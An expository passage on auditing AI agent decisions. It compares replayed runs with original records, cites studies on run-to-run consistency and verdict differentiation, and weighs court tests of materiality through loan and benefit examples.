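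Comparing records can't reveal a step that all of them leave out. Khatchadourian showed this with 48 runs whose decisions and steps matched within each case. Deleting the first tool call from every record, or even all the calls, left the agreement score at 100 percent.

### Whether a different route matters

Not every change in the decision process matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, running each task ten times per model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which tools were used and 0.69 for the inputs.

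Agents that called tools in a stable order were more likely to succeed. Combinations of model and task with a highly stable order produced correct results in 90.2 percent of runs, compared with 61.2 percent for the rest. Stability of the inputs had no statistically significant connection with success. Yagubyan concludes that differences in inputs, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" in a directory that ignores capitalization, are mostly harmless.

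This is good evidence against treating every changed input as a material difference. But the study measured whether the agent completed the task, and reviewers often ask about something else. In DQ-003, all three runs ended in escalation, so the different search terms did no harm by that measure. But a reviewer who asked what precedent the agent had relied on would get the wrong answer from a replay that used a different search term from the original run.

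Variation between runs also has some value as a warning sign. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to four models ten times each. The models took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of steps per question. When a model used at most two sequences, it was right on 82 to 87 percent of questions, compared with 41 to 65 percent when it used four or more. Much of that gap arose because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. An auditor with no other evidence could still sensibly start with decisions that vary from run to run.

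A consistent decision may still be wrong. In Mehta's experiment, 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently. Khatchadourian found something similar with two programs that decide whether a banking agent may take an action. Both were tested repeatedly on invented situations with known rules. One program gave its usual verdict 98.7 percent of the time but followed the rules in only 54.5 percent of its answers. The other gave its usual verdict 93.1 percent of the time and followed the rules in 82.6 percent of its answers.

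### Matching verdicts from chains of agents

The records varied even more in Han's experiments with chains of agents. In each chain, the first few agents read the case, every later agent read only the reports that earlier agents passed on, and only the last agent gave a verdict. Han ran a chain of ten agents ten times on each of the 32 constructed finance cases, using the model's default settings with the temperature unset. No case had identical records in all ten runs.

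The text differed between runs at every stage in all 32 cases. Even so, on average 74.7 percent of a case's runs gave its usual verdict. But in 25 of the cases, at least one run gave a different verdict from the others.

Different text can have the same meaning, so Han also used a looser rule, under which two reports match if they contain the same numbers and mention the same permitted actions, whatever the wording or order. A case passes only if the reports match at every stage in every run. With a single agent, 8 of the 32 cases passed on the smaller of two Llama models and 3 on the larger. With five or more agents, none did. Comparing only the actions raised the single-agent result to 18 cases on both models. With five agents, this comparison passed one case on the smaller model and none on the larger.

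The rule can produce both false matches and false mismatches. It matches "approve" with "do not approve" because both mention the same action. It also matches "income 50, debt 20" with "income 20, debt 50". But it does not match "0.42" with "42 percent", although they mean the same thing.

Longer chains also have more stages that can fail to match. If each stage had an independent 90 percent chance of matching, a single agent would pass 90 percent of the time, while a ten-stage chain would pass only about 35 percent of the time. The score of zero for long chains therefore shows only that the matching verdicts are no evidence that the process stayed the same, not how much its substance changed.

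### Systems that stop telling cases apart

Han then varied the length of the chain, with five runs per case. One agent gave its usual verdict in 91.2 percent of runs, and five agents did so in 75.0 percent. With forty agents the figure rose to 87.5 percent, but the chain had begun to give similar cases the same answer regardless of their details. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, whereas shorter chains had cleared some and escalated others.

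Repeating one case can't reveal a different decision process. If one system denies an applicant based on the facts and another denies everybody, both will deny that applicant every time. A tester needs at least two cases with different correct answers, and a measure that compares decisions between cases.

Han's measure is called verdict differentiation. For one type of case it is

D = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

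Here k is the number of permitted verdicts, and each p is the share of cases that have a given verdict as their usual one. A verdict that no case receives adds nothing to the sum. D is 0 if all the cases receive the same verdict and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the verdicts. Suppose a system denies 30 of 32 applicants, refers 2 and approves none. The shares are 0.9375, 0.0625 and 0, and D is 0.213. When there are several types of case, Han averages D across them. On the constructed cases, this average fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty.

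To check this on real data, Han drew 32 applications from the credit experiment. The old scoring model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10, which gives a differentiation of 0.997. None was among the 23 whose outcome had changed in the refresh. These are some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B, the smaller model:

| Set-up | Runs giving the usual verdict | Cases with identical records | Usual verdicts | D |
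|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, temperature zero | 100% | 32 of 32 | 32 approved | 0 |
| 10 agents, temperature zero | 98.1% | 21 of 32 | 15 denied, 15 referred, 2 approved | 0.804 |
| 10 agents, temperature not set | 61.9% | 0 of 32 | 19 denied, 13 referred | 0.615 |
| 50 agents, temperature not set | 74.4% | 0 of 32 | 30 denied, 2 referred | 0.213 |

The single agent at temperature zero would pass the strictest test of reproduction because its records were identical to the last byte. But it approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 whom the old scoring model had denied. An auditor who re-ran any one of these approvals would get a perfect match and could easily conclude that the agent had assessed the application properly. The auditor would have to compare applicants to see that the agent had approved everyone in the sample.

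The larger Llama model also settled on one answer in a chain of fifty agents, but it referred 30 of the 32 applicants, whereas the smaller model had denied 30. Han suggests that the arrangement of the agents determines whether a long chain falls back on one answer, and the model determines which answer that is. The claim about arrangement is less certain for two reasons. The single small agent approved everybody without any chain, and adding agents also lengthened the text each run produced and changed how many reports were in circulation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the arrangement itself.

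A high differentiation score does not guarantee good decisions, since a system that sorted applicants into three equal groups by surname would score 1. A low score may also be correct if the cases are alike. The measure is also unstable with so few cases. When Han recalculated it for the larger model on the constructed cases, using three runs per case instead of five, the value for forty agents rose from 0.214 to 0.414.

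The two Llama models have only 3 and 8 billion parameters, and few banks would let either of them decide on a loan. Han also tried Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, on the constructed cases. Its differentiation started at 0.749 and fell by 68 percent in the longest chain, but Han tested only three chain lengths and did not run it on the real applications. The experiments therefore don't show how common the problem is in practice. They do show that perfect repetition doesn't prove an application received any consideration, because one system that repeats itself perfectly while approving everyone is a sufficient counterexample.

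### Four kinds of reproducibility

For these reasons, Han describes reproducibility as a profile of separate measurements, with differentiation as a check alongside them:

| Measurement | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Historical reproducibility | The decision a replay gives today and the decision originally made | Share of cases in which the two match |
| Current reproducibility | The decisions from repeated runs of today's system | Share of runs giving the most common decision for their case, averaged over cases |
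| Process reproducibility | The steps that matter to the reviewer, either in a replay and the original or in repeated runs today | Share of replays that match the original, or share of cases in which all of today's runs match |
| Exact reproducibility | The complete records of repeated runs, character for character | Share of cases in which all the records are identical |

The refreshed credit model has a historical reproducibility of 0.988, because 1,914 of the 1,937 decisions stayed the same. For case 2270 alone, its historical reproducibility is 0 and its current reproducibility is 1. A reviewer therefore can't use an average over many cases to answer a question about one applicant.

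Current reproducibility also has a minimum above zero, which makes poor results look better than they are. If a system has three permitted verdicts, the most common one must account for at least a third of the runs, even if the system chooses at random. Exact reproducibility, by contrast, can fall to zero.

If the complete records of today's runs are identical, then the steps and decisions in those runs are identical too. But Han's exact measure compares today's runs only with each other, so it doesn't test whether they match the original decision. A replay is an exact reproduction of that decision only if its output and steps also match the record made at the time of the decision.

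Matching only the historical decision is an even weaker test, since the two purchasing runs with the same APPROVE label would pass it. Only the historical form of process reproducibility compares a replay with how the organisation reached its decision. It requires a preserved record of the original steps and a rule for which of them matter. Among Han's studies, only the credit experiment could provide that record, because the old model had survived. In the chains of agents, Han could only compare present-day runs with each other, using a rule that cannot distinguish "approve" from "do not approve".

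## How courts decide whether a difference matters

Han's rule for comparing the steps of two runs was crude, but any comparison needs a rule for which differences matter. Courts have developed several such rules. American judges decide whether an experiment was similar enough to an accident for a jury to see it, and judges in several countries decide whether an official's mistake was serious enough to justify overturning a decision.

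### Re-creating an accident for a jury

In June 2005 a loaded railcar rolled down a track at a cereal plant in Georgia and hit two others. The cars ran over Doug Burchfield, who lost the use of his legs. He sued the railway company CSX, claiming that he had applied the car's hand brake and that it had failed to hold. CSX said he had never applied it, and showed the jury a silent video of a test that a railway expert ran after the accident. The expert used the same car with the same load, first where Burchfield had supposedly left it and then on a steeper slope. Both times, the brake held the car for more than twenty minutes. The jury found for CSX.

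In *Burchfield v. CSX Transportation, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge should not have admitted a video CSX used to re-create the event. A party that re-creates an event for a jury has to show that the conditions were substantially similar. They don't have to match precisely, but they must allow a fair comparison on "the particular issue to which the test is directed". Here, the issue was whether the railcar's brake would hold after Burchfield had applied it. CSX relied on the plant's safety manager, who had watched the filming and could describe the car and the two locations, but didn't know whether somebody had tightened the brake harder than a normal person could.

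Even if the load, the slope and the car's mechanical condition matched, nobody could vouch for how the expert had applied the brake. CSX could not ask the expert, because the trial judge had treated the rest of the expert's work as privileged. The appeal court contrasted this with a pipe bomb case in which it had accepted videos of explosions. The expert who built the bombs for those videos had testified that they were virtually identical to the defendant's.

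New York State courts' *Demonstration+Experiment*, part of a guide to evidence law, explains that inconsequential differences in a re-creation affect the weight of the evidence, not whether the jury may see it. In New Hampshire, *State v. Leroux* (1990) confirmed that judges exclude an experiment if its conditions were "materially different", because such an experiment would be irrelevant and likely to mislead the jury.

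CSX also argued that its video only illustrated general principles, in which case it would not have had to show similar conditions. The court rejected this because CSX had repeatedly told the jury that the car, its load and its condition were the same as on the day of the accident. The distinction is well established. In *Carr v. Suzuki Motor Company* (1983), the Supreme Court of Arkansas required similar conditions for a re-enactment, but not for an experiment that shows the general properties of a material.

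A bank could use the same run of today's credit model to show a general trait, such as how scoring models treat missed payments, or to prove why the old model denied case 2270. The second use would re-enact a decision, so the bank would have to show that the two versions were similar on the disputed point, and Han's results show that they were not.

### A tendency to influence the decision

The law on false statements has a much looser test. Juozas Kungys became an American citizen in 1954 after giving a false date and place of birth. In 1982 the government tried to revoke his citizenship under a statute that covers the concealment of a "material fact". In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed its test from the law of perjury and similar crimes. A false statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the official decision, even if it does not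 change the result.

The Court used figures to illustrate how little this requires. Suppose the truth might have led officials to investigate, and an investigation might have uncovered a reason to refuse citizenship. The Court thought it would make little difference whether the probabilities of these two steps were 100 and 20 percent, 20 and 100, 51 and 51, or even 30 and 30. Multiplying each pair gives a 20, 20, 26 or 9 percent chance that the truth would have exposed a disqualifying fact. Each chance is below 50 percent, so the truth probably would not have changed the decision in any of these examples.

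The government still had to prove the tendency by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence. This high standard of proof is compatible with the low threshold, since a court can be very sure that a lie had a 20 percent chance of affecting a decision.

Justice Scalia, writing for three of the eight justices on this point, found that the government had not proved that Kungys's false birth details were material. The lower court had reasoned that the true details would have contradicted his visa papers and probably led to an investigation. Scalia wrote that the misstated fact had to bear on whether Kungys qualified for citizenship, and that an inconsistency between documents was not enough. By the same reasoning, a mismatch between a decision record and a reconstruction is not material just because it looks suspicious, though it may be a good reason to investigate.

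The three justices also thought that proof of a material falsehood should create a presumption that the person had not qualified for citizenship. The person could rebut it by showing that they had probably met the requirement in question. An official would therefore not have to prove, decades later, exactly what would have happened if the person had told the truth.

### Who has to show harm

The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs must tell people who claim disability benefits what evidence they still need and who has to obtain it. Woodrow Sanders, a veteran of the Second World War, said that a bazooka explosion in 1944 had eventually blinded his right eye. The department told him what evidence he needed, but not which parts he had to obtain himself. A lower court presumed that any such omission had harmed the claimant. The department could rebut this presumption only by showing that the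 claimant had known the missing information or could not legally have received the benefit.

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that presumption 6–3. It held that judges should look at the record of each case, and that outside criminal law the person challenging a decision must normally show that the error caused harm. Sanders had never said what further evidence a proper letter would have led him to find, so the error was harmless.

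The Court was less sure about Patricia Simmons, whose case it decided at the same time. The department accepted that her military service had damaged the hearing in her left ear, but had not told her how to prove that the damage had become bad enough for compensation. Her hearing had grown steadily worse, and she had missed an examination because the department had not notified her of it. The Court sent her case back to be examined more closely.

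The majority thought it unreasonable to make the department prove that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. It also thought challengers are usually at least as able as their opponents to explain how an error hurt them. Justice Souter, in dissent, would have put the burden on the department because it has a legal duty to help veterans with their claims, and because bearing the burden would give it a strong incentive to send proper letters.

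### A decision that could realistically have been different

In Australia, an official's breach of a legal condition usually invalidates a decision only if the breach was material. The High Court set out this principle in *Hossain* (2018), reasoning that Parliament would not normally want a decision to fail because of a mistake that did no practical injustice. In *SZMTA* (2019), a majority defined a breach as material if the decision could realistically have been different without it, and put the burden of proof on the person challenging the decision.

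*MZAPC v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2021) shows how heavy that burden can be. A man from India had asked a tribunal to review the refusal of his protection visa. The immigration department sent the tribunal his criminal record, which included a conviction for giving a false name, along with a notice restricting disclosure of the record. The tribunal never told him about the notice, and the government conceded that this was unfair.

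The High Court of Australia accepted that, if the tribunal had held the applicant's false-name conviction against him, it could have reached a different decision had he known about the notice. But he had to prove that the tribunal had probably used the conviction. He lost because the tribunal's written reasons did not mention the conviction and there was no other evidence that it had been used. AUSPUBLAW's *An onus of 'almost nothing'* (2022) reports that the judges split four to three over whether the applicant should bear the burden of proof.

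The majority in *MZAPC* required the court to establish, on the balance of probabilities, how the official actually made the decision before asking whether a different decision was a realistic possibility. Any gap in that reconstruction counts against the challenger.

The second step is easier. In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), a tribunal had refused to restore the visa of a Vietnamese man with several convictions. It had misapplied three of the factors it had to consider. For instance, it held against him that he had reoffended after a warning about his visa, although there was no evidence of any warning. A lower court thought the mistakes made no difference because so much else counted against him.

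All the judges of the High Court disagreed. According to McDonald-Norman's *What If*, they explained that it was enough if the decision "could, not would" realistically have been different. This test rules out fanciful or improbable possibilities, but is otherwise "not demanding or onerous". The lower court had erred by working out for itself how the tribunal would have weighed the remaining factors. Daly's *New Material* notes that once a challenger has shown a material error, the decision falls unless the outcome would inevitably have been the same.

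McDonald-Norman recalls a judge who asked whether a wall of ten bricks falls if one or two are removed. The answer depends on how the bricks support each other. With Han's credit model, a reviewer can test whether an input matters by changing it and recalculating the score. A tribunal's overall judgment can't be tested this way, which is why the High Court warned judges against guessing.

Changing one input can also be misleading, as the Federal Court of Australia's reasoning in *Smith v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025) suggests. Rangi Smith lost his visa after being sentenced to 14 months in prison. A tribunal found he failed the legal test of good character, partly on grounds it had not warned him about. His prison sentence alone meant he failed, so a warning could not have changed that finding. But a warning might have led him to give evidence about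 his community work, which could have helped him on the separate question of whether there was another reason to restore the visa.

The first judge found no material error because the tribunal had considered the two questions separately. On appeal, the court held that a judge must not assume that any part of the original reasoning would have stayed the same. The same caution applies to an agent that chooses its own steps. If a reviewer adds a missing fact but replays the old tool results, the agent cannot find further evidence that the fact might have led it to seek. This problem does not arise with a fixed formula, unless the new fact would have led a person to change other inputs.

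### Outcomes that were highly likely anyway

*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) sets out the English test in section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which applies when someone asks the High Court to review an unlawful public decision. The court must refuse a remedy if it thinks it "highly likely" that the outcome for that person would not have been "substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The court therefore does not have to be certain, or to find that the two outcomes would have been identical.

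Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* describes a council that closed an adult education centre without consulting its users. The Court of Appeal thought it possible, and perhaps probable, that the council would have closed the centre anyway, but it quashed the closure because that outcome was not "highly likely".

In *Hippolyte* (2025), the Home Secretary had unlawfully limited her discretion in an immigration case, and the first judge relied on section 31(2A) to refuse a remedy. According to Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court reversed such a refusal. Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) concludes from the case that a public authority normally needs evidence, such as a witness statement, to show that it would have done the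 same. A reconstruction could provide some of that evidence, particularly if a program made the decision by a fixed formula.

### One missing field under five tests

Suppose a program refuses housing benefit to anyone whose monthly income after childcare costs is above $1,500. It refuses a claim from Ms Hale, who complains that it ignored her childcare costs. The agency has the old version of the program and every input except the childcare field, which it did not store. It sets that field to zero and runs the program again. The program calculates her income as $1,620 and refuses the claim.

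Ms Hale would have been entitled to the benefit if her costs had been at least $120. She has no receipts and can't remember what they were, but 30 percent of claimants with similar families and earnings have costs that high.

Under the substantial-similarity rule, the agency could not use this run to show that the program had counted her costs. The agency has to show that the conditions were similar, and the missing field is the thing in dispute, as the force on the brake was in Burchfield's case. If Ms Hale had complained instead that the program wrongly counted a loan as income, a judge could decide that the missing field did not matter and admit the run.

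To apply the other four tests, assume for now that the program did ignore her costs. The table gives the likely results if 30 percent of similar claimants have costs of at least $120, and if only 10 percent do:

| Test | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | At 30 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial similarity | The run was similar on the disputed point | Agency | Run excluded | Run excluded |
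| *Kungys* | The omission tended to influence the decision | Ms Hale | Material | Material |
| *Sanders* | The omission did harm | Ms Hale | Harmless | Harmless |
| Australian materiality | The decision could realistically have been different | Ms Hale | Refusal invalid | Refusal probably invalid |
| Section 31(2A) | The outcome was highly likely to be the same | In practice, the agency | Refusal can be quashed | Remedy probably refused |

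*Kungys* and *Sanders* lead to opposite results because Ms Hale can prove that childcare costs affect the calculation, but not that they would have helped her. A $200 invoice would change the result under *Sanders* because it would lower her income to $1,420.

If the chance of a different decision was 30 percent, Ms Hale wins under both the Australian and the English test. A different decision was a realistic possibility, and the same decision was probable but not highly likely. At 10 percent, she may win under the Australian test but lose under the English one, because a different decision could still be a realistic possibility even though the same one was highly likely. These courts have not attached percentages to their thresholds, so the results at 10 percent are less certain.

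The assumption that the program ignored Ms Hale's costs matters a great deal because these tests, apart from the substantial-similarity rule, judge errors in decisions, not gaps in reconstructions. The court usually knows that somebody lied or made a mistake, and has to decide how much it mattered. When a field is missing from a reconstruction, the original decision may not have contained an error.

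If the program worked properly, the refusal means that the missing field contained less than $120, because a higher figure would have led to an approval. If Ms Hale could prove that she had reported costs of $200, something must have gone wrong, even though nobody knows what the field contained. If she had reported $80, the refusal would have been correct whether or not the program counted it.

If Ms Hale can't prove what she reported, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under *MZAPC* she would have to prove that the program had ignored her costs, so she would lose. The agency would then benefit from its own failure to store the field. Rules on lost evidence deal with gaps more directly, but the one in *Trombetta* applies only to criminal cases.

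The reasoning in *Sanders* offers some support for dividing the burden. The Court expected challengers to explain the harm partly because they usually know at least as much about it as their opponents. Ms Hale is better placed than the agency to know what she spent on childcare, but only the agency could have recorded what the program received. It would be fairer for each side to prove what it was in a position to know.

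### When an unfair procedure changes nothing

A test that depends on the outcome can excuse an unfair procedure. Carey (2021), in *Problems with the Threshold of Materiality*, recounts that the majority in *SZMTA* let decisions stand because any unfairness could not have changed them. The Court of Appeal's *Bradbury CA Judgment* describes an English planning committee that granted permission without considering legally required assessments. The first judge found the breach but relied on section 31(2A) to refuse a remedy, and the claimant appealed.

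Part of the objection is that a court that decides a fair hearing would have changed nothing has to rely on evidence from the unfair one. It doesn't know what the person would have said or how the official would have responded. An agency also has less reason to follow the rules if it can expect to defend its decision by showing that it would have decided the same way anyway.

Courts treat some failures as material in themselves. In Australia, a decision is invalid if the official was biased, if a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect bias, or if the result was unreasonable. The challenger does not also have to show that the decision could have been different. American courts can consider the perceived fairness of the proceedings when deciding whether an error was harmless. In England, a court may depart from section 31(2A) for reasons of "exceptional public interest", as the Court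 of Appeal notes in *Coulthard v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Services*.

A case that the High Court of Australia discussed in *MZAPC* shows how much the type of failure can matter. A tribunal received highly prejudicial information about an applicant and failed to disclose the notice that covered it. That failure was not material, because the tribunal had not used the information to decide the case. But the decision was still invalid for apparent bias, because the tribunal might have read the information and a fair-minded observer might have suspected that it had a subconscious influence.

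This reply answers only part of the objection, because many unfair procedures still have to meet the materiality test. The applicant in *MZAPC* lost even though the government admitted that the tribunal had treated him unfairly.

The exceptions matter for a reconstruction because some records are important even if they could not have changed the outcome. Suppose the law requires an official with no personal interest in the case to review every benefit refusal, and Ms Hale suspects that the official who reviewed hers had a conflict of interest. If the agency did not record who the official was, it cannot answer her complaint, even if a new run proves that she was not entitled to the benefit.

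## How to define material equivalence

The legal tests are for judging how much a known difference matters. Anyone comparing a replay with a record must first decide what counts as a difference, and two people who decide differently can disagree about whether the same two runs match.

### What to compare

*Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes five levels at which someone can compare two runs of an agent:

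| Level | What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | A denial that became a referral |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | A lookup that only one run made |
| Sequence of tools | The tools, their order and any repetitions | A repeated lookup |
| Sequence with inputs | The above, and what the agent sent to each tool | The same lookup for a different person |
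| Sequence with inputs and results | The above, and what each tool returned | A new answer to the same request |

The four levels that concern tools are nested. Deleting the results from the richest record leaves the sequence of tools with their inputs. Deleting the inputs leaves the sequence of tools, and ignoring order and repetition leaves the set. Identical records stay identical after the same deletion, so two runs that agree at one level also agree at every level derived from it. They can still differ at a richer level. For example, if one run fetches the applicant's credit file and another fetches a stranger's, they use the same tool with different inputs.

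The decision does not fit into this order because the tool names do not determine the final label, as the runs of GPT-OSS 20B showed.

The level of comparison affects how many differences a reviewer finds. In the older runs of the compliance and data tasks, Khatchadourian found 627 groups of repeated runs with matching decisions, and the sequence of tools varied in 122 of them. Only the order changed in 17 of these groups, the agent used the same tools a different number of times in 58, and the set of tools changed in 47. Comparing only the sets would therefore have missed 75 of the 122. In 36 of the 47, the change involved a tool that controls or carries out an action, and such a change is more likely to matter than a repeated lookup.

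In the July 2026 runs, comparing results as well as inputs did not reduce agreement further, because the tools in that experiment always returned the same result for the same request. A real credit bureau updates its files, so its results would need to be compared separately.

Before comparing records, someone also has to remove formatting differences, such as when two programs list the same fields in a different order. But a different account number is usually a real difference, and *Replayable Financial Agents* warns against discarding fields just to improve the agreement score. It also recommends keeping missing data separate from an empty result. An empty list of tools may mean that the agent used none or that the recorder failed.

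Reordered steps need a more careful rule. The theory of Mazurkiewicz traces, which *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) sets out, provides one. The rule requires a list of which actions depend on each other, for instance because they write to the same place in memory. Two sequences are equivalent if one can be changed into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring actions that do not depend on each other.

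Suppose an agent fetches a credit file (C), checks the applicant's employment (E) and calculates a score (S) from both. The sequences CES and ECS are equivalent because neither lookup depends on the other. CSE is not equivalent to them because the agent calculated the score before checking employment. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on finding faults in groups of agents, observes that the dependencies in a run usually allow several orders, but the log shows only one.

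Someone still has to decide which actions are independent, and language models make this harder. The two lookups may be independent as requests for data, but the order in which the model reads the results could affect what it writes next.

Another approach is to score how closely two runs match. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds the environment a coding agent worked in, repeats the agent's original tool calls there, and has another agent score each result against the recorded one. The average score is a reasonable measure of how well the environment was rebuilt, but a poor test of whether a single decision was reconstructed. If 19 calls score 1 and a required approval scores 0, the average is still 0.95. The average also excludes calls without a score, so a missing result may not lower it.

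### Han's relation and reversible stages

Han defines material equivalence between whole traces, relative to an evidentiary standard σ. Han writes T ≡σ T′ when traces T and T′ are materially equivalent under that standard. This relation sorts all possible traces into equivalence classes, and [T]σ is the class that contains T. Someone reconstructing a decision then only has to find the right class, not the exact trace.

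Han applies this to a chain of stages, each of which receives the previous stage's output. A stage is reversible under σ if its output, together with whatever record the organisation kept, is enough to identify the group of the earlier state:

(Sₖ, Bₖ) → [Sₖ₋₁]σ

Here Sₖ is the output of stage k, Bₖ is the record kept of that stage, and Sₖ₋₁ is the state before it.

Suppose an agent reads an income of $48,000 in a loan application and tells the next agent only that the applicant's income is sufficient. It would have reported the same thing for an income of $61,000. If the reviewer only needs to know whether the income met the lender's minimum, the two figures are materially equivalent and the stage is reversible without a further record. If the reviewer needs to check the exact figure, the stage is reversible only if someone recorded it.

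Han proves that a summary cannot be reversed from its output alone if it merges states that differ materially. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it corrects the common intuition that removing more text does more harm. Depending on the standard, a summary can drop nine-tenths of the text harmlessly or become irreversible by dropping a single number. The definition also lets an organisation work out how much it has to keep.

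A stage can discard facts about the applicant and still be reversible, as long as the standard treats those facts as immaterial. Preserving every fact about the applicant does not guarantee reversibility, because the stage might, for instance, drop the name of the lending rule that an earlier agent applied.

Han assumes the relation ≡σ without explaining how to construct it, which is the main gap in the account. For the experiments, Han used the crude rule of comparing numbers and permitted actions, but acknowledges that better measures are needed to tell legally important discrepancies from cosmetic ones.

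### Governance equivalence

Pang and colleagues come closer to a usable rule. They call two runs "governance-equivalent" if they match in six respects, which the purchasing example can illustrate:

| Respect | What it means for a purchase |
|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | Both runs have the required evidence, such as a supplier alert and a budget response |
| Applicable policies | The same purchasing rules apply to both |
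| Authority path | Authority for the purchase reaches the approver in an equivalent way |
| Critical constraints | Both pass or fail the same mandatory checks |
| Commitment class | Both end in the same kind of commitment |
| Outcome constraints | The same requirements apply to the result, such as recording whether the order went out |

A policy can be valid without being applicable. For example, a purchasing rule may be the current version but cover only orders below a certain amount. Two runs that cite the same version can therefore differ in whether the rule applies, if the order is too large in only one of them.

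Pang and colleagues then put every difference into one of four classes. A difference is unresolved if the evidence is too weak to classify it. Otherwise, it is critical if it breaches a mandatory rule on authority, evidence, review or the isolation of the replay from real systems. Any other change in the six respects is material, and everything else is benign. A critical difference is therefore a particularly serious kind of material difference.

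How often a run occurs does not affect its class. If nine replays out of ten skip a required escalation, the tenth may be the only valid one. This sensibly departs from measures that treat the most common result as the standard.

The six respects suit an auditor checking whether a company committed its money properly, but they may not suit someone who was refused a loan. Two runs could have the same evidence coverage because both include a credit file, even if the files contain different debts. Pang and colleagues do not say how similar the contents have to be when the difference changes neither the applicable policy nor the commitment.

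### Tests with injected faults

Pang and colleagues tested their classification on a public log of travel-permit cases. The log contained no agents or tool failures, so the researchers added both. They paired each of 30 cases with 11 scenarios, but dropped one scenario, a critical timeout, because it required a request above 50,000 and none of the cases had one. This left 300 instances, of which 180 were benign, 30 material and 90 unresolved.

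They then gave the classifier increasing amounts of information. At first it had only the graph of each run, which links the evidence, tools, policies and approvals. Next they added the state of the tools from what they call the replay contract, a list of the conditions under which the replay runs. Finally they added the results of verification checks.

| Information available | Unresolved instances found | Recall |
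|---|---|---|
| Graph of the run | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Graph and tool states | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
| Graph, tool states and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of truly unresolved instances that the classifier recognised. With only the graph, it called all 90 benign, so its recall was zero. A tool that times out without leaving an entry produces the same graph as a tool that works, so the classifier found no difference and labelled the timeout benign.

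A recall of 1.0 shows that the added information helps, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a real company. The researchers chose the faults and supplied the fields that revealed them, and a failure nobody had anticipated might have no field to reveal it. Without the dropped scenario, the test also contained no critical instances, so it does not show whether the classifier would recognise the most serious differences.

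In another test with a similar limitation, the researchers asked what each decision depended on in seven constructed cases. Someone with only the final output could answer 6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 14 percent for someone who also had the ordered trace and 100 percent with the full graph. The perfect score was to be expected because the correct answers came from the graph.

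A language model reading the log may not be able to replace these records. Two separately prompted models agreed on 55 percent of 20 travel-permit cases when they labelled them from the log's text alone.

### Equivalent for which question?

Computer scientists have long defined equivalence by what an observer can see. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, gives the example of two programs that add 47 and 85. One carries digits, as children learn at school, and finishes in three operations. The other repeatedly moves 1 from the second number to the first, which takes 85 operations. The programs are equivalent for a user who sees only the answer, 132, but not for a programmer investigating why the computer is slow.

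If every detail counted, no two different processes would be equivalent. A useful definition of material equivalence therefore has to limit which differences count. For a reviewer, it is natural to count only those that could affect the answer to the question they have to decide.

Let Q(t) be the correct answer to the reviewer's question if t is what happened. An original decision process o and a reconstruction r are materially equivalent for that question if

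Q(o) = Q(r)

The reviewer rarely knows everything about o, so several courses of events may fit the evidence. If all of them lead to the same answer as r, the reconstruction is equivalent. If none does, it is materially different. If only some do, equivalence is unresolved.

A definition of material equivalence has to cover what happened in the original decision, not only whether the decision was justified, because a replay that used entirely different evidence could also justify it.

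### Six differences in one loan denial

Suppose an agent at a lender fetches an applicant's credit file, checks her employment, and queries an outside service for reports of identity theft in her name. A formula returns a score of 0.612, and the lender denies applications that score 0.55 or above. Before the denial letter goes out, a loan officer has to confirm that the file is complete but does not reassess the applicant.

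Three reviewers look at the denial. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against her and whether the lender had checked that the debts were hers. The supervisor wants to know whether the lender followed its approved procedure. A court has to decide whether the letter gave the principal reasons the lender actually used. The table classifies six reconstructions, each of which differs from the original in one way:

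| Difference | Applicant | Supervisor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent words an internal note differently | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| The agent checks employment before the credit file | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| The score is 0.613 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| The agent reads a newer credit file | Material | Benign | Material |
| An officer's confirmation appears that the original lacked | Benign | Critical | Benign |
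| The identity-theft service answers, but the original log has no result | Unresolved | Unresolved | Benign |

The difference in the note is harmless because the meaning is the same and nobody outside the lender received it. If the wording of the letter had changed, the court would have to look more closely. The order of the lookups is harmless as long as neither lookup affected the other. A score of 0.613 is still far above the cutoff, and the difference is harmless if the letter would list the same reasons. If the lender had promised exact reproduction, the supervisor might still want to know where the extra 0.001 came from.

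The newer credit file shows that the applicant has since paid off a credit card. The replay returns 0.584, so the lender would still deny the loan, but the card balance, which was the main reason for the original denial, is no longer a reason. The applicant would check the wrong facts, and the court would compare the letter with the wrong reasons. The supervisor can still accept the replay as an account of the procedure if the log separately identifies the model and the file that the lender originally used.

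For the supervisor, the added confirmation hides a breach of a mandatory rule. It does not affect the facts or reasons behind the score, because the officer only checks that the file is complete.

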